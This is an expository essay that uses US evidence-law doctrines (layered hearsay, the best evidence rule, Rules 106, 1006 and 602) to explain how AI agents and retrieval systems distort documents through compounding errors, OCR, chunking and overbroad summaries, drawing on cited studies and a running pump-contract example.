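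Recall rose by about 5 percentage points, but the standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain. With the instruction, the orchestrator cited more, but not always the right things. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, while citation mistakes of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%.

### How errors build up

Suppose each layer distorts a claim with probability e, and no later layer repairs it. The chance that the claim is still intact after n layers is:

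(1 − e)^n

If each layer of reporting has a 5% error rate, the chance that a claim is still accurate is 86% after three layers, 60% after ten and 36% after twenty.

The formula assumes that each layer fails independently of the others, but real layers do not. Some claims are harder to restate than others, so a plain date may stay correct through every rewrite while a deadline with two conditions goes wrong at the first. The claims that are still correct after the early layers are then mostly easy ones, and later layers lose a smaller share of them. If the same model writes every layer, it may also misread a sentence the same way each time, which does no further damage after the first misreading. Dependence can also increase errors, because an agent that drops a qualification gives the next agent a sentence that is easier to misunderstand.

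Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much repeated rewriting damages documents. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and asked for edits in pairs, with the second edit undoing the first. One task was to split a charity's ledger into a file for each expense category, then merge the files back in date order. A model that made no errors would end up with the original ledger. After ten pairs, or 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had damaged 25% of the content on average.

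Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8% after the first pair. If it had kept losing content at that rate, it would have finished at 72% (0.968^10), but it finished at 80.9%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 began almost level, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%. A model's score after one pair is therefore a poor guide to its score after ten.

About 80% of the damage came from a few disastrous rounds, each of which lowered a document's score by at least ten points. Gemini had at least one such round in 38% of its runs. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly introduced errors into content they kept, which a reader is less likely to notice. The damage was greater in longer documents. GPT-5.4 finished at 91.4% on documents of about 750 words and at 59.9% on documents ten times as long. The four OpenAI models that tried tools for editing files and running code lost an average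 of 6 more points with the tools than without them.

These models date from early 2026 or before. Laban and colleagues also studied editing, where the model should preserve everything, while an agent that condenses its notes has to leave things out, so its errors may follow a different pattern. Still, a developer who tests an agent on two or three steps and finds few mistakes has learned little about how accurate it will be at the fortieth step.

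### Every layer, or only the last?

Reports of reports lead to errors in court and in AI systems for the same reason, which is that each person or agent in a chain can vouch only for what reached them. The Space Force example shows that careful work at the end of the chain does not correct a fabrication at the start.

Even in court, Rule 805 is an incomplete answer to layered hearsay, because a judge approves each layer separately and does not combine their risks. Five layers that are each 90% reliable might all qualify, but if they fail independently, the whole chain is reliable only 59% of the time. The fact-finder has to allow for this when deciding how much weight to give the evidence.

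Instead of checking every layer, software can sometimes skip to the source. The standard citation test compares the final sentence directly with the cited page, so it can catch a distortion that any agent introduced. The Space Force sentence would fail it. A court often can't do this, because the bystander has disappeared and only the policeman's version remains. For a user deciding whether to believe a sentence, one check against the source is usually more useful than five checks along the way.

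Checks at each layer are useful for other reasons. They show a developer which agent to fix, and they work when the system no longer has the original page. But Hirsch and colleagues' method and the standard test both go back no further than the web page. Neither would have revealed that the policeman in *Johnson v. Lutz* was repeating what strangers had told him. Rule 805 is most useful to AI developers here. An agent should pass on both the name of whoever first made a claim and the page where it found the claim, and should look for a reason to trust each of them.

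### The colleague's summary of the contract

The deadline clause in the pump contract is a verbal act, so the first layer of hearsay is the colleague's account of it. If summarising contracts is a regular part of the colleague's job, the colleague had a duty to get the date right. But the colleague may have skipped the contract and taken the date from a supplier's salesman over the phone. The summary would then have the same weakness as the police report, and a reader couldn't tell from the text. The agent can ask the colleague where the date came from.

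The agent's notes add another layer of reporting. Suppose it shortens "the colleague's summary gives 28 February" to "contract deadline: 28 February". The final answer may then cite the contract, which the agent never opened. A standard citation check would pass, because the contract contains that date. The fifth step of the test by Hirsch and colleagues should catch the switch, because the date came from the summary, which the answer does not cite. Neither check would find the later amendment.

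## When the original must be produced

The supplier has a simpler objection to the colleague's summary than hearsay. The contract exists, so anyone who wants to prove its terms should produce it. American lawyers call this rule the best evidence rule, a name that has long misled people.

### A broad principle and a narrow rule

Early English law treated a deed as the right itself, not just as a record of it. *Even Better Than the Real Thing* (Miller, 2008) describes the doctrine of profert in curia, under which a party who sued on a document but could not produce it lost the rights it had created. *Ford v. Hopkins* (1700) let a party explain why the original was missing, but courts still enforced the requirement. In 1814, a man trying to remove an alleged squatter from his land in Connecticut offered a certified copy of his deed from the town clerk's records. The state's highest court held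 that he had to produce the deed itself or explain its absence.

Geoffrey Gilbert's treatise stated a much broader principle, that a party must offer the best proof the facts allow. Lord Hardwicke repeated it in *Omychund v. Barker* in the 1740s, saying that evidence had to be "the best that the nature of the case will allow". This is the most famous statement of the principle, and it comes from a case that let evidence in. The court accepted testimony from Hindu witnesses in Calcutta who had not sworn a Christian oath.

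Modern American law requires much less. Under Rule 1002, a party needs the original of a writing, recording or photograph only to prove what it contains. In *Seiler v. Lucasfilm* (1987), a copyright case, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit explained that the rule does not demand "the best evidence in every case". A buyer can testify to having paid for a pump without producing the receipt, even if the receipt would be more convincing, but needs the receipt to prove what was written on it.

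Judges long explained the rule as a defence against fraud, since a party who hid the original could offer an altered copy. Wigmore was not persuaded, noting that the rule also excludes copies offered in good faith and does not apply to physical objects. The Ninth Circuit reasoned more broadly that legal rights often depend on precise wording, which witnesses seldom remember, and that copies can be wrong or incomplete. A witness can usefully describe a car crash in their own words, but paraphrasing a contract clause may change its meaning.

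### Copies and missing originals

Rule 1001 counts any printout or screen display of electronic data as an original if it accurately reflects the data, so a contract that exists only as a file can have hundreds of originals. A photocopy or scan of a paper contract is a duplicate. Rule 1003 treats a duplicate like the original unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity or the circumstances make it unfair to use the duplicate. Courts have found it unfair to use a copy that left out an important part of the original.

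Judges almost never uphold an objection to a copy based on doubts about the original's authenticity. Miller describes a 2005 employment case in which a hotel company offered a copy of a typed, signed statement attributed to its engineer. The engineer testified that he had not typed it and had not signed any typed statement, but the court admitted the copy. Miller argues that judges should exclude a copy whenever the opponent has enough evidence to create a real dispute about the original, especially now that almost anyone can alter a digital file convincingly.

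Rule 1004 excuses a party from producing the original in four situations:

- All the originals are lost or destroyed, and the proponent did not lose or destroy them in bad faith.
- No court process can obtain the original.
- The opponent had the original, knew that it would be an issue at the trial, and failed to produce it.
- The document has little to do with the main dispute.

If one of these excuses applies, the rule has no order of preference among substitutes, so a party may offer a photocopy or a witness's recollection. AI developers should not copy that part. An agent that cannot open a contract should prefer a full copy to somebody's summary. (Rule 1006 has separate conditions for summaries of records too bulky to examine in court.)

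When a certificate under Rule 902(14) shows that the hashes of an electronic file and its copy match, a copying error is extremely unlikely, and the opponent gets notice and a chance to challenge the certificate. But the hash is computed from the stored file, and an AI system usually works from text that a program has extracted from that file, so a matching hash cannot show whether the extraction was accurate.

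### Drawings made after the film

Lee Seiler, a graphic artist, claimed that the giant Imperial Walkers in the Star Wars film *The Empire Strikes Back* copied his creatures, the Garthian Striders. He said he had created and published them in 1976 and 1977. He obtained his copyright in 1981, a year after the film came out, and deposited what he called reconstructions of the drawings. He had no originals, and no document from before the film showed that the creatures existed.

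After a seven-day hearing, the trial judge found that Seiler had testified falsely and had lost or destroyed the originals in bad faith. That ruled out the first excuse in Rule 1004, so his reconstructions were inadmissible, and he had no case without them. He argued on appeal that the requirement to produce originals covered words and numbers but not art. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the definition of a writing includes the "equivalent" of words and numbers, and because his claim depended on exactly what the originals looked like.

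The appeals court had reasons to distrust the reconstructions even if Seiler had been honest. He made them four to seven years after the supposed originals, so he could have forgotten details, and seeing the film could have changed his memory without his noticing. His copyright certificate did not help, because it covered the reconstructions he had deposited, and nothing on it suggested that the Copyright Office knew they were reconstructions.

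A language model that quotes a document from memory is also reconstructing it. Its training data may have included the document along with hundreds of later paraphrases and misquotations, all of which may influence the wording it generates. A correct link next to such a quotation is a bit like Seiler's certificate, since it is genuine but does not show that the wording matches the original.

### Is the rule still worth having?

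In 1966 the evidence scholars Edward Cleary and John Strong argued that the rule had lost much of its purpose. By then each side in a civil case could use discovery to obtain the other's documents before trial and compare any copy with the original. They thought the rule was still useful where discovery was weak, for example in criminal cases, or when a document was abroad or turned up unexpectedly. Cleary was later the chief drafter of the federal rules, which kept the requirement but added broad exceptions.

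English judges went further and abandoned the best evidence rule. In 1969 Lord Denning wrote that courts admit all relevant evidence and that its quality affects only its weight. *Best evidence rule laid to rest*, a note from the law firm CMS, describes a 2001 appeal in a case that Bruce Springsteen had brought without the originals of certain documents. The Court of Appeal accepted other proof because there was a reasonable explanation for the missing originals, and it confirmed that the rule no longer exists.

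Dale Nance, an American evidence scholar, argued in 1988 that Gilbert's broad principle still held and explained much of evidence law, including the hearsay rule. In his view, these rules exist mainly to make parties bring the best evidence they can reasonably get, and secondarily to protect jurors from being misled.

The critics' argument is weaker for AI than for courts because it depends on an opponent who has seen the original, and someone who reads an AI answer usually has not. Nance's principle is a better guide, but it depends heavily on what "reasonably" means, and a developer has to decide which originals are worth the trouble of producing.

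### Altered quotations and links to copies

The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, measured how often AI assistants misquote their sources. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters checked answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted the least.

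Gemini described Viktor Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", in quotation marks, but the phrase was not in the source provided. Other changes were smaller. ChatGPT said that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", but according to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". The EBU and BBC also found that Gemini said a British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the law banned their sale and supply. Software can easily detect an invented quotation by searching the source for the exact words, if it has the source.

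AI search tools often fail to find the source. In February 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight of them for CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts whose original appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. The AI tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek misattributed 115 of its 200 excerpts.

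Some tools identified the right article but linked to a copy. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions of three of the ten Texas Tribune articles. USA Today had blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article.

Links to syndicated copies deprive publishers of readers, but they probably do less harm to the reader than the other errors. An authorised copy is much like a duplicate under Rule 1003, and its wording is probably right, although it may lack a later correction. An unofficial copy, which the free version of Perplexity cited for one Tribune article, is riskier because a stranger could have altered it. (The Tow Center ran each query once, and companies have since replaced these models, so the percentages are of historical interest.)

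Readers may not notice which version they have. In another article, CJR reports that people in one study looked for names such as CNN among the citations and often trusted the answer without clicking. Clicking does not always lead to the original either. Gemini cited a Wikipedia page for a claim about Elon Musk. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled Le Monde article.

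### What text extraction leaves out

An agent can open the right document and still get the wrong text. Many contracts are scans, and optical character recognition (OCR) can make errors when it turns the page images into text for retrieval. In *OCR Hinders RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect with 8,498 questions about documents from seven fields, including law and finance. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved text.) Even the best OCR tools left a gap of at least 14% compared with clean text.

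Zhang and colleagues found that recognition errors consistently made answers worse, while differences in formatting affected only some systems. They classed bold and italic markers as irrelevant to meaning, which is reasonable for most documents but can cause serious errors with a contract.

*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the pump case. Someone strikes out "ninety (90)" in a contract's delivery deadline and replaces it with sixty days, and cuts the daily penalty from $5,000 to $2,000 in the same way. The OCR program gets every character right but drops the lines through the old figures. The extracted text gives the deadline as "ninety (90) sixty (60) days", and the model's answer attributes the inconsistency to drafting errors in the contract.

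They tested ten OCR tools on 570 documents, most of which were types that cause trouble in business systems. For each type, they compared the accuracy of the OCR with that of the answers based on it.

| Kind of document | OCR accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Several fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Watermarks | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Formatting that carries meaning | 82.9% | 52.8% |
| Tables that run across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
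| Very long pages | 23.6% | 42.6% |

Watermarks damaged many characters, but the model could usually work out the answer from the rest of the page. Where formatting carried meaning, the OCR was slightly more accurate, but nearly half the answers were wrong. The model usually had the right passage but misunderstood it. With PaddleOCR-VL, the tool with the best average, the system retrieved about 11 points less of the relevant evidence than with perfect text, while answer accuracy fell by 41 points.

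One remedy is to give the model the page image, either with the text or instead of it. When Sun and colleagues replaced the text with images, GPT-5's average accuracy fell from 73.5% to 52.9%. Documents with meaningful formatting were the main exception. A developer might therefore use extracted text for most pages and add the image only for the clause that decides the answer.

An altered document can also do more damage than a missing one. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), a Llama model judged English claims with 80% accuracy when it had the correct evidence. Accuracy fell to 56% when the researchers removed some of the key evidence, and to 22% when they altered it in misleading ways. Random OCR errors should do less harm than edits designed to mislead, but if OCR drops the line crossing out an old deadline, the effect is much the same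 as a deliberate edit.

### Documents that change

Agents also edit documents, so the file an agent consults may contain mistakes the agent made earlier. Laban and colleagues found that leading models damaged a quarter of a document's content over 20 edits. When they extended the test to 100 edits with four OpenAI models, none of the scores levelled off, and GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, ended below 60%. Adding files on the same topic that the edits did not need made the damage worse by roughly 2 to 8 points after 20 edits.

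Python code survived much better, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later, scored 71.5%. But *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of 210 editing tasks, found that agents did substantially worse when they had to keep track of longer tasks and preserve a document's structure. The simplest protection is to store the original where agents cannot change it and have them quote from that.

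An agent can also erase someone else's work even when its own edit is correct. Suppose it opens a shared file to change the title, and a colleague revises a clause before the agent saves. If the agent saves the copy it first read, with only the title changed, it overwrites the colleague's revision.

*RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by tying each edit to a particular version of the files. Before the agent starts, one model proposes limits on which files the agent may change, how many lines it may alter and which passages it must keep. Another model can review these limits. Software then computes an identifier from the starting version, the limits and the proposed edit, and saves the edit only if the identifier still matches. If somebody has changed the files, the agent must start again from the new version.

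In one experiment, Chen and colleagues deliberately introduced faults while three models worked on 30 editing tasks. Ordinary patches let through 132 faults in 180 runs. With the limits in place, no faults got through in 360 runs, and the agents completed between 84% and 89% of the tasks. Git, the usual program for managing versions of code, merged the changes without conflict in 176 of 180 runs but let through 123 faults. This is because it checks whether edits conflict, not whether anyone authorised them. A set-up failure left the formal version of the experiment inconclusive. The tasks were small edits to documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the method cannot check whether the text is true.

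Sometimes a document is unaltered but out of date. In 2025 Copilot told a BBC journalist that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and cited a BBC article from 2006. The best evidence rule doesn't help here, because the 2006 article is an original. An agent has to look for newer documents itself, whereas in court the opponent would be expected to produce them.

### When the original is worth fetching

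Opening an original takes time and may require payment or someone's permission. Rule 1002 suggests when to open one, but it needs some adjustment for AI. A warehouse worker who saw the pump arrive can say so without producing the carrier's log. A manager who knows about the arrival only from the log is proving the log's contents and has to produce it. An agent is always in the manager's position, so the rule, read literally, would require an original for almost everything the agent says.

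A more practical approach is to distinguish claims about wording from claims about the world. If the answer depends on the words of a clause, statute or speech, there is usually only one place to check them, and a small error in the wording can reverse the answer. By contrast, the date a pump arrived may appear in a scan log, a warehouse receipt and an installer's timesheet. If these records are independent and agree, an error in one copy matters much less.

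The stakes matter too, which is roughly why Rule 1004 excuses documents that have little to do with the main dispute. Fetching the original is worthwhile if:

chance that it would correct the answer × cost of the wrong answer > cost of fetching it

If there is a 2% chance that a summary misstates a term on which a $5,000 penalty depends, opening the contract is worth up to $100 and usually costs a few cents. Nobody will know the exact probability, but checking the original normally costs so little that an agent should do it by default for quotations, deadlines and legal definitions. A secondary page is fine for a background remark about how pumps work.

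### The contract deadline

The deadline depends on the contract's wording, so the agent should open the pump contract instead of relying on the colleague's summary. But the contract alone still gives 28 February. The agent has to establish the agreement as it stood when the pump arrived, so it should also search for amendments by contract number.

If the parties had changed the date by hand on the contract, the extracted text might read "28 February 5 March", and the agent would have to look at the page image. The agent also needs the contract's exact words to settle which event counts as delivery, and a one-page summary could easily leave them out. If delivery means arrival at the manufacturer's door, and the carrier's log is right, the pump was one day late.

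## Excerpts and summaries

An agent that opens the pump contract may still read only part of it. Most systems give the model a few passages at a time, and late in a long task the model may have only a summary. People also quote selectively in court, sometimes on purpose, so the law has one rule for excerpts and another for summaries.

Under Rule 106, when a party introduces part of a statement, the other side may insist on adding any other part, or a related statement, that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time". The idea is much older than the rule. At a seventeenth-century treason trial, the English politician Algernon Sidney argued against the use of selected pieces of his manuscript. The rule brings in only what the fact-finder needs to avoid being misled, not the whole document. It also lets the other side insist on the missing part immediately, because a correction hours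 later may not undo the first impression.

### John Rainey's letter

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988) arose from the crash of a Navy training plane in Alabama in July 1982, which killed the instructor, Barbara Ann Rainey, and her student. Their spouses sued the manufacturer, blaming a loss of engine power called rollback. The company blamed the pilots.

John Rainey, the instructor's husband, was also a Navy flight instructor. Months after the crash, he had written the Navy's investigator a long letter arguing that rollback was the most probable cause. The company called him as a witness and asked about two passages in the letter. In one, he said his wife had tried to cancel the flight, partly because her student was tired. In the other, he said someone in her plane had turned abruptly when another aircraft came into view. Rainey agreed he had written both.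 His own lawyer then asked whether he had also named rollback as the most probable cause in the letter, but the judge blocked the question because it asked for an opinion. The jury found for the company.

Both extracts were accurate. But jurors who heard nothing else from the letter could easily have concluded that Rainey thought of rollback only when he decided to sue. The Supreme Court held that they had received a "distorted and prejudicial impression" and that the judge should have allowed the question. The Court did not need Rule 106 for this, because if one side's extract is misleading, the part that corrects it is relevant under the ordinary rules. Two justices dissented on this point because they thought Rainey's lawyer had not explained it clearly to the trial judge.

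The jury also saw a shortened version of the Navy's report. It included the investigator's conclusion that the pilots' failure to keep a proper distance was the most probable cause, and his remark that nobody could determine exactly what had happened. It omitted the paragraph before the conclusion, where he had written that a rollback was still possible. Rainey's lawyers never objected to the deletion, though they had good reason to want that paragraph included.

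### What the 2023 amendment settled

The old Rule 106 covered only written and recorded statements, and it did not mention hearsay. If a prosecutor read out a suspect's statement "I bought the gun" but omitted the next sentence, "I sold it a year before the murder", the defence could ask for the second sentence, and the prosecutor could object that it was hearsay. Courts disagreed about whether this objection should succeed. According to a federal committee's account reprinted by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025), some courts held that a party who misleads the fact-finder with part of a statement forfeits the right to object to the rest.

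The amendment adopted that result. It kept the existing fairness standard and took effect in December 2023, according to Carolina Academic Press' *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023), which reprints the drafters' note. If fairness requires the missing part, a hearsay objection no longer keeps it out. The rule now also covers unrecorded spoken statements. States can keep narrower rules. Pennsylvania's version still requires a written or recorded statement and does not mention hearsay, according to Pennsylvania Courts' *Rule 106. Remainder of or Related Writings or Recorded Statements* (2025).

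### When a summary counts as evidence

Rule 1006 allows a party to prove the contents of voluminous records with a summary, chart or calculation if the court cannot conveniently examine the records. The party must make the originals or duplicates available for the other side to examine or copy, and the judge may order the party to produce them in court. To show how often the carrier delivered late, the manufacturer could offer a one-page table based on 4,000 scan records, as long as the supplier could check the records. The colleague's summary of the pump contract would not qualify, because a court can easily read one contract.

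Some courts had told juries that a Rule 1006 summary was "not evidence". The drafters' note to the amended rule calls this a mistake, because the summary exists to prove what the records contain. Since December 2024 the rule has stated that the summary is evidence, whether or not anyone has introduced the records.

A new Rule 107 took effect the same day and governs illustrative aids, such as a timeline a lawyer shows to help the jury follow an argument. According to the text in Mondaq's *A Picture's Worth a Thousand Words*, an aid is not evidence, and the jury may not take it into deliberations unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause. The same chart could fall under either rule, depending on whether a party uses it to prove what the records contain or only to explain other evidence.

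AI developers can make the same distinction. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reading AI legislation that shows users generated summaries and diagrams, but lets only passages from the source documents support an answer. An agent could likewise use its notes to find its place in a contract, but it would have to return to the contract before stating a deadline.

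### How a passage loses its exception

The simplest way to split a document into passages is to cut it at a fixed length, often with some overlap. *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026) notes that these cuts frequently fall in the middle of a sentence.

Cutting at natural breaks can also separate a rule from its limits. *CRAwLeR* (2026), which tests legal search, gives an example from a Polish law on firefighters who work in civilian institutions. Paragraph 1 makes the head of their fire service unit their disciplinary superior. Paragraph 2 adds that this does not affect the powers of the civilian institution's head. The dataset splits the law at line breaks, so the paragraphs become separate passages. A reader who saw only the first paragraph might think the civilian head had no authority over the firefighters.

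The pump contract could go wrong in the same way. Suppose clause 2 defines delivery and clause 7 requires delivery by 28 February, "subject to clause 15". Clause 15 adds a day to the deadline for each day the manufacturer's site was closed. The amendment, in a separate file, replaces "28 February" in clause 7 with "5 March".

1. The program splits the contract, and clauses 2, 7 and 15 end up in different passages. The amendment is a passage of its own.
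2. An employee asks whether the pump arrived by the deadline. Clause 7 ranks first because it mentions the pump, delivery and a date. Clause 15, which is about site closures, and the one-line amendment have little in common with the question, so both rank low.
3. The software gives the model the five best passages, which do not include clause 15 or the amendment.
4. A few steps later, the agent condenses clause 7 to "contract deadline: 28 February". The words "subject to clause 15" are gone, so nothing in its notes suggests that there is an exception.
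5. The agent compares this date with the carrier's log and answers that the pump was six days late, citing clause 7.

The cited clause does contain that date, but the rest of the agreement could change the answer:

| Text the agent has read | Answer |
|---|---|
| Clause 7 | Six days late |
| Clause 7 and the amendment | One day late |
| Clauses 7 and 15 and the amendment, if the site was closed for one day | On time |
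| Clauses 2 and 7 and the amendment, if delivery means handing the pump to the carrier | Two days early |

An agent that reads all of clause 7 can follow its reference to clause 15. But it can't find the amendment by following references, because the contract was signed first and doesn't refer to it. Instead, the agent has to search for documents that mention the contract.

### Putting the context back

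In *StrucChunk*, Singh, Tripathi and Singh (2026) tested a way to keep legal passages intact. Their program splits laws at section boundaries and labels each passage with its place in the law, such as the chapter and article. If a section refers to another, the program adds text from the other section to the passage. On 501 questions about India's code of criminal procedure, the right section appeared among the top five results 80.4% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a standard system. Better splitting accounted for 88% of the gain, and a better search method for the rest.

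The program kept 97.6% of the cross-references together with the text they pointed to, while standard splitting kept none. But it was built to do this, so the figure is weak evidence that people get better answers. On questions about Thai financial law that depended on a cross-reference, the added text improved retrieval by only 2.3%. Singh and colleagues did not test the final answers. They also report that following cross-references only after retrieval did not consistently improve the overall performance of an earlier Thai system.

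Gaikwad and colleagues tested several remedies on 356 questions that a language model had written about legislation. Their system adds neighbouring text to short passages, searches again if it has too little evidence, and checks each statement against the passages it cites. They measured recall, the average share of relevant passages among the first fifteen results.

| Version | Recall |
|---|---|
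| Full system | 83.0% |
| Without neighbouring text | 80.6% |
| Without checking statements | 76.5% |
| Without repeated searches | 73.7% |
| Best simple search | 80.5% |

Repeated searching seems to matter much more than neighbouring text, but the comparison exaggerates its value because the system was designed to search several times. With only one round, it did worse than an ordinary single search. The full system beat the best simple search by only 2.5 points. The study measured retrieval rather than the accuracy of answers.

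### Facts without their conditions

Some systems reduce a document to triples instead of storing its passages. Each triple has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (supplier, must deliver by, 28 February). This makes facts easy to combine, but it often discards a claim's scope and exceptions, as Campi, Pinciroli Vago and colleagues (2026) point out in *MDER-DR*. Their system attaches a short description to each triple, based on the original passage and the ones before and after it. It scored 0.79 out of 1 on one set of general-knowledge questions, compared with 0.48 for the best alternative, and 0.67 compared with 0.61 on another. The researchers have not yet tested the parts of the system separately, so it is unclear how much the restored context contributed.

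*KGCaRe* (2026) describes a more direct approach. After a first pass extracts the facts, a second prompt tells the model to look specifically for conditions, exceptions and alternatives. For the pump contract, the second pass should catch "subject to clause 15", as long as the system still has the full text of clause 7.

Conditions are hard to extract even when a system has a field for them. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) converted documents such as the EU AI Act into structured rules. When the model was given one sentence at a time, it missed qualifiers in the surrounding text, and whole paragraphs worked better. A language model then scored how closely the extracted fields matched human work, from 0 to 1. GPT-5-mini scored 0.54 for requirements but only 0.44 for conditions. A second step that checked and repaired the output raised the score for requirements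 slightly, but not the one for conditions. The score for exceptions was 0.91, though this may be because many rules have no exceptions and two empty fields count as a match.

### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can also drop the limits on a claim and make it broader. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

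- a claim about a particular group becomes a claim about a whole category;
- a result in the past tense becomes a general truth in the present tense;
- a description becomes a recommendation.

One paper reported that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses and the 26 weeks.

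Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. Most of the models' summaries had many more:

| Summaries with a broad conclusion, out of 100 | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Telling the models to be accurate usually made the problem worse. Setting them to produce their least random output reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries experts had written for a medical journal's digest. The AI summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion.

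These counts depend on wording, and the study did not assess whether the broader claims were justified. Changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" is often harmless. The dulaglutide summary is more serious, because a doctor could act on it.

The models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have directly repeated the test on newer ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which included DeepSeek-V3.1, warns that chatbots may still summarise findings more broadly than the scientists who reported them would accept. *SciZoom* (2026) found that cautious wording in abstracts on machine learning and language processing fell by 22.8% after language models came into use. This drop fits the same pattern, but researchers may have changed their style for other reasons.

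### Who asks for the rest?

Rules 106 and 1006 both rely on an opponent who can read the full document and has a reason to do so. John Rainey knew what the extracts left out because he had written the letter. Someone who reads an AI answer usually does not know what is missing, and may not look. Gaikwad and colleagues watched 24 people use their system to study two bills. Many trusted the answers more because they had citations, but few opened the citations to check them. One participant praised the citations as a way to cross-check sources, but said, "I have not checked the sources here."

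An automatic citation check cannot fully replace the opponent. The checker in Gaikwad and colleagues' system triggers another search if the cited passage does not support a statement, but clause 7 does support the old deadline, so the checker would not trigger one.

A better substitute is a second search for text that could change the answer. Before stating the deadline, the agent could search for the contract number and "clause 7", together with words such as "amend", "replace" and "except". Keyword search suits this task because the amendment has to name the clause it changes. The agent can also read the whole contract instead of a few passages. The median document in Gaikwad and colleagues' collection is nine pages long, which a current model can easily read at once, although 77 of the 3,653 documents have more than 1,000 pages.

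Developers could also assign a second model to argue against the answer. It would need the full documents, since a reviewer with the same five passages would have the same gaps. But *Sci2Pol* (2025) found that leading models, when asked to verify claims about scientific papers, often accepted overstated ones as fully supported. It may work better to ask the second model to quote a sentence from the document that would change the answer. Software can then check that the sentence is there.

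Any test of these substitutes should count false alarms as well as wrong answers. Almost any clause might conceivably matter, so a second model could flag every answer, and people would soon ignore it.

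## Speaking from the document or from memory

An agent that has the whole pump contract in front of it may still answer from what its language model learned about contracts in training. It can state what "delivery" usually means without using the clause that defines it. If it then cites that clause, a reader cannot tell whether the answer came from the clause or from training. Courts have a similar difficulty telling whether a witness who is holding a document is reading from it or speaking from memory.

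Under Rule 602, a witness may testify about a matter only if there is enough evidence to support a finding that they have personal knowledge of it. That evidence can be the witness's own testimony. According to the drafters' note in Justia's *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge*, someone who testifies to a fact that the senses can perceive must have had the opportunity to observe it and actually have observed it. Expert opinions are exempt. The rule does not require a good memory, so courts had to decide how to treat witnesses who once knew something and have forgotten it.

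### A licence number on a receipt

In August 2005 a truck hit a car waiting at a traffic light in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and drove away. A cheerleading coach, Patricia Clark, chased it and called out the licence number, and her squad turned the number into a chant to remember it for the police. The case never went to trial, but Niehoff (2021), in *Recollections Refreshed and Recorded*, imagines a trial in which Clark had written the number on the back of a restaurant receipt and can no longer recall it.

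Suppose Clark looks at the receipt and the memory comes back. She remembers that the letters sounded like "hit and run" and that the digits 666 made her think of evil. She can then testify from memory, and her testimony is the evidence. Lawyers call this refreshed recollection. The receipt only prompts her memory, so the hearsay rule does not apply to it, and almost any object could be used to do that.

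Anyone can have written the paper used to revive a witness's memory. In *Baker v. State* (1977), the trial judge stopped the defence from showing a police officer a report by two other officers, because the report was not the officer's personal knowledge. The appeals court held that this was a mistake, because the defence was entitled to find out whether the report would revive the officer's own memory.

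Now suppose Clark recognises her handwriting, but the number means nothing to her. The receipt itself has to be the evidence, which makes it hearsay. Rule 803(5), the exception for recorded recollections, admits it on three conditions:

- The witness once knew about the matter but cannot now remember it well enough to testify fully and accurately.
- The witness made the record, or adopted it, while the matter was fresh in their memory.
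- The record accurately reflects what the witness knew.

The party relying on the record may have it read aloud, but the jury can have the document itself only if the other side offers it as an exhibit. Niehoff calls this rule "downright bizarre" because the document is the evidence and a witness might read it badly.

These conditions require a witness willing to vouch for the record. In a Texas murder case that Niehoff describes, a witness named Reginald Taylor admitted that his signature was on a statement to the police, but claimed to remember nothing about making it. The trial court let the statement in anyway, and in 1998 the appeals court reversed the conviction.

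According to the Third Circuit's *United States v. Riccardi* (1949), the main difference between the two doctrines is the witness's ability "to testify from present knowledge". A dishonest witness who remembers nothing can recite a paper as if from memory, which gets its contents before the jury without meeting the conditions of Rule 803(5). A witness who does remember can also claim to have forgotten, so that a carefully prepared statement replaces live answers.

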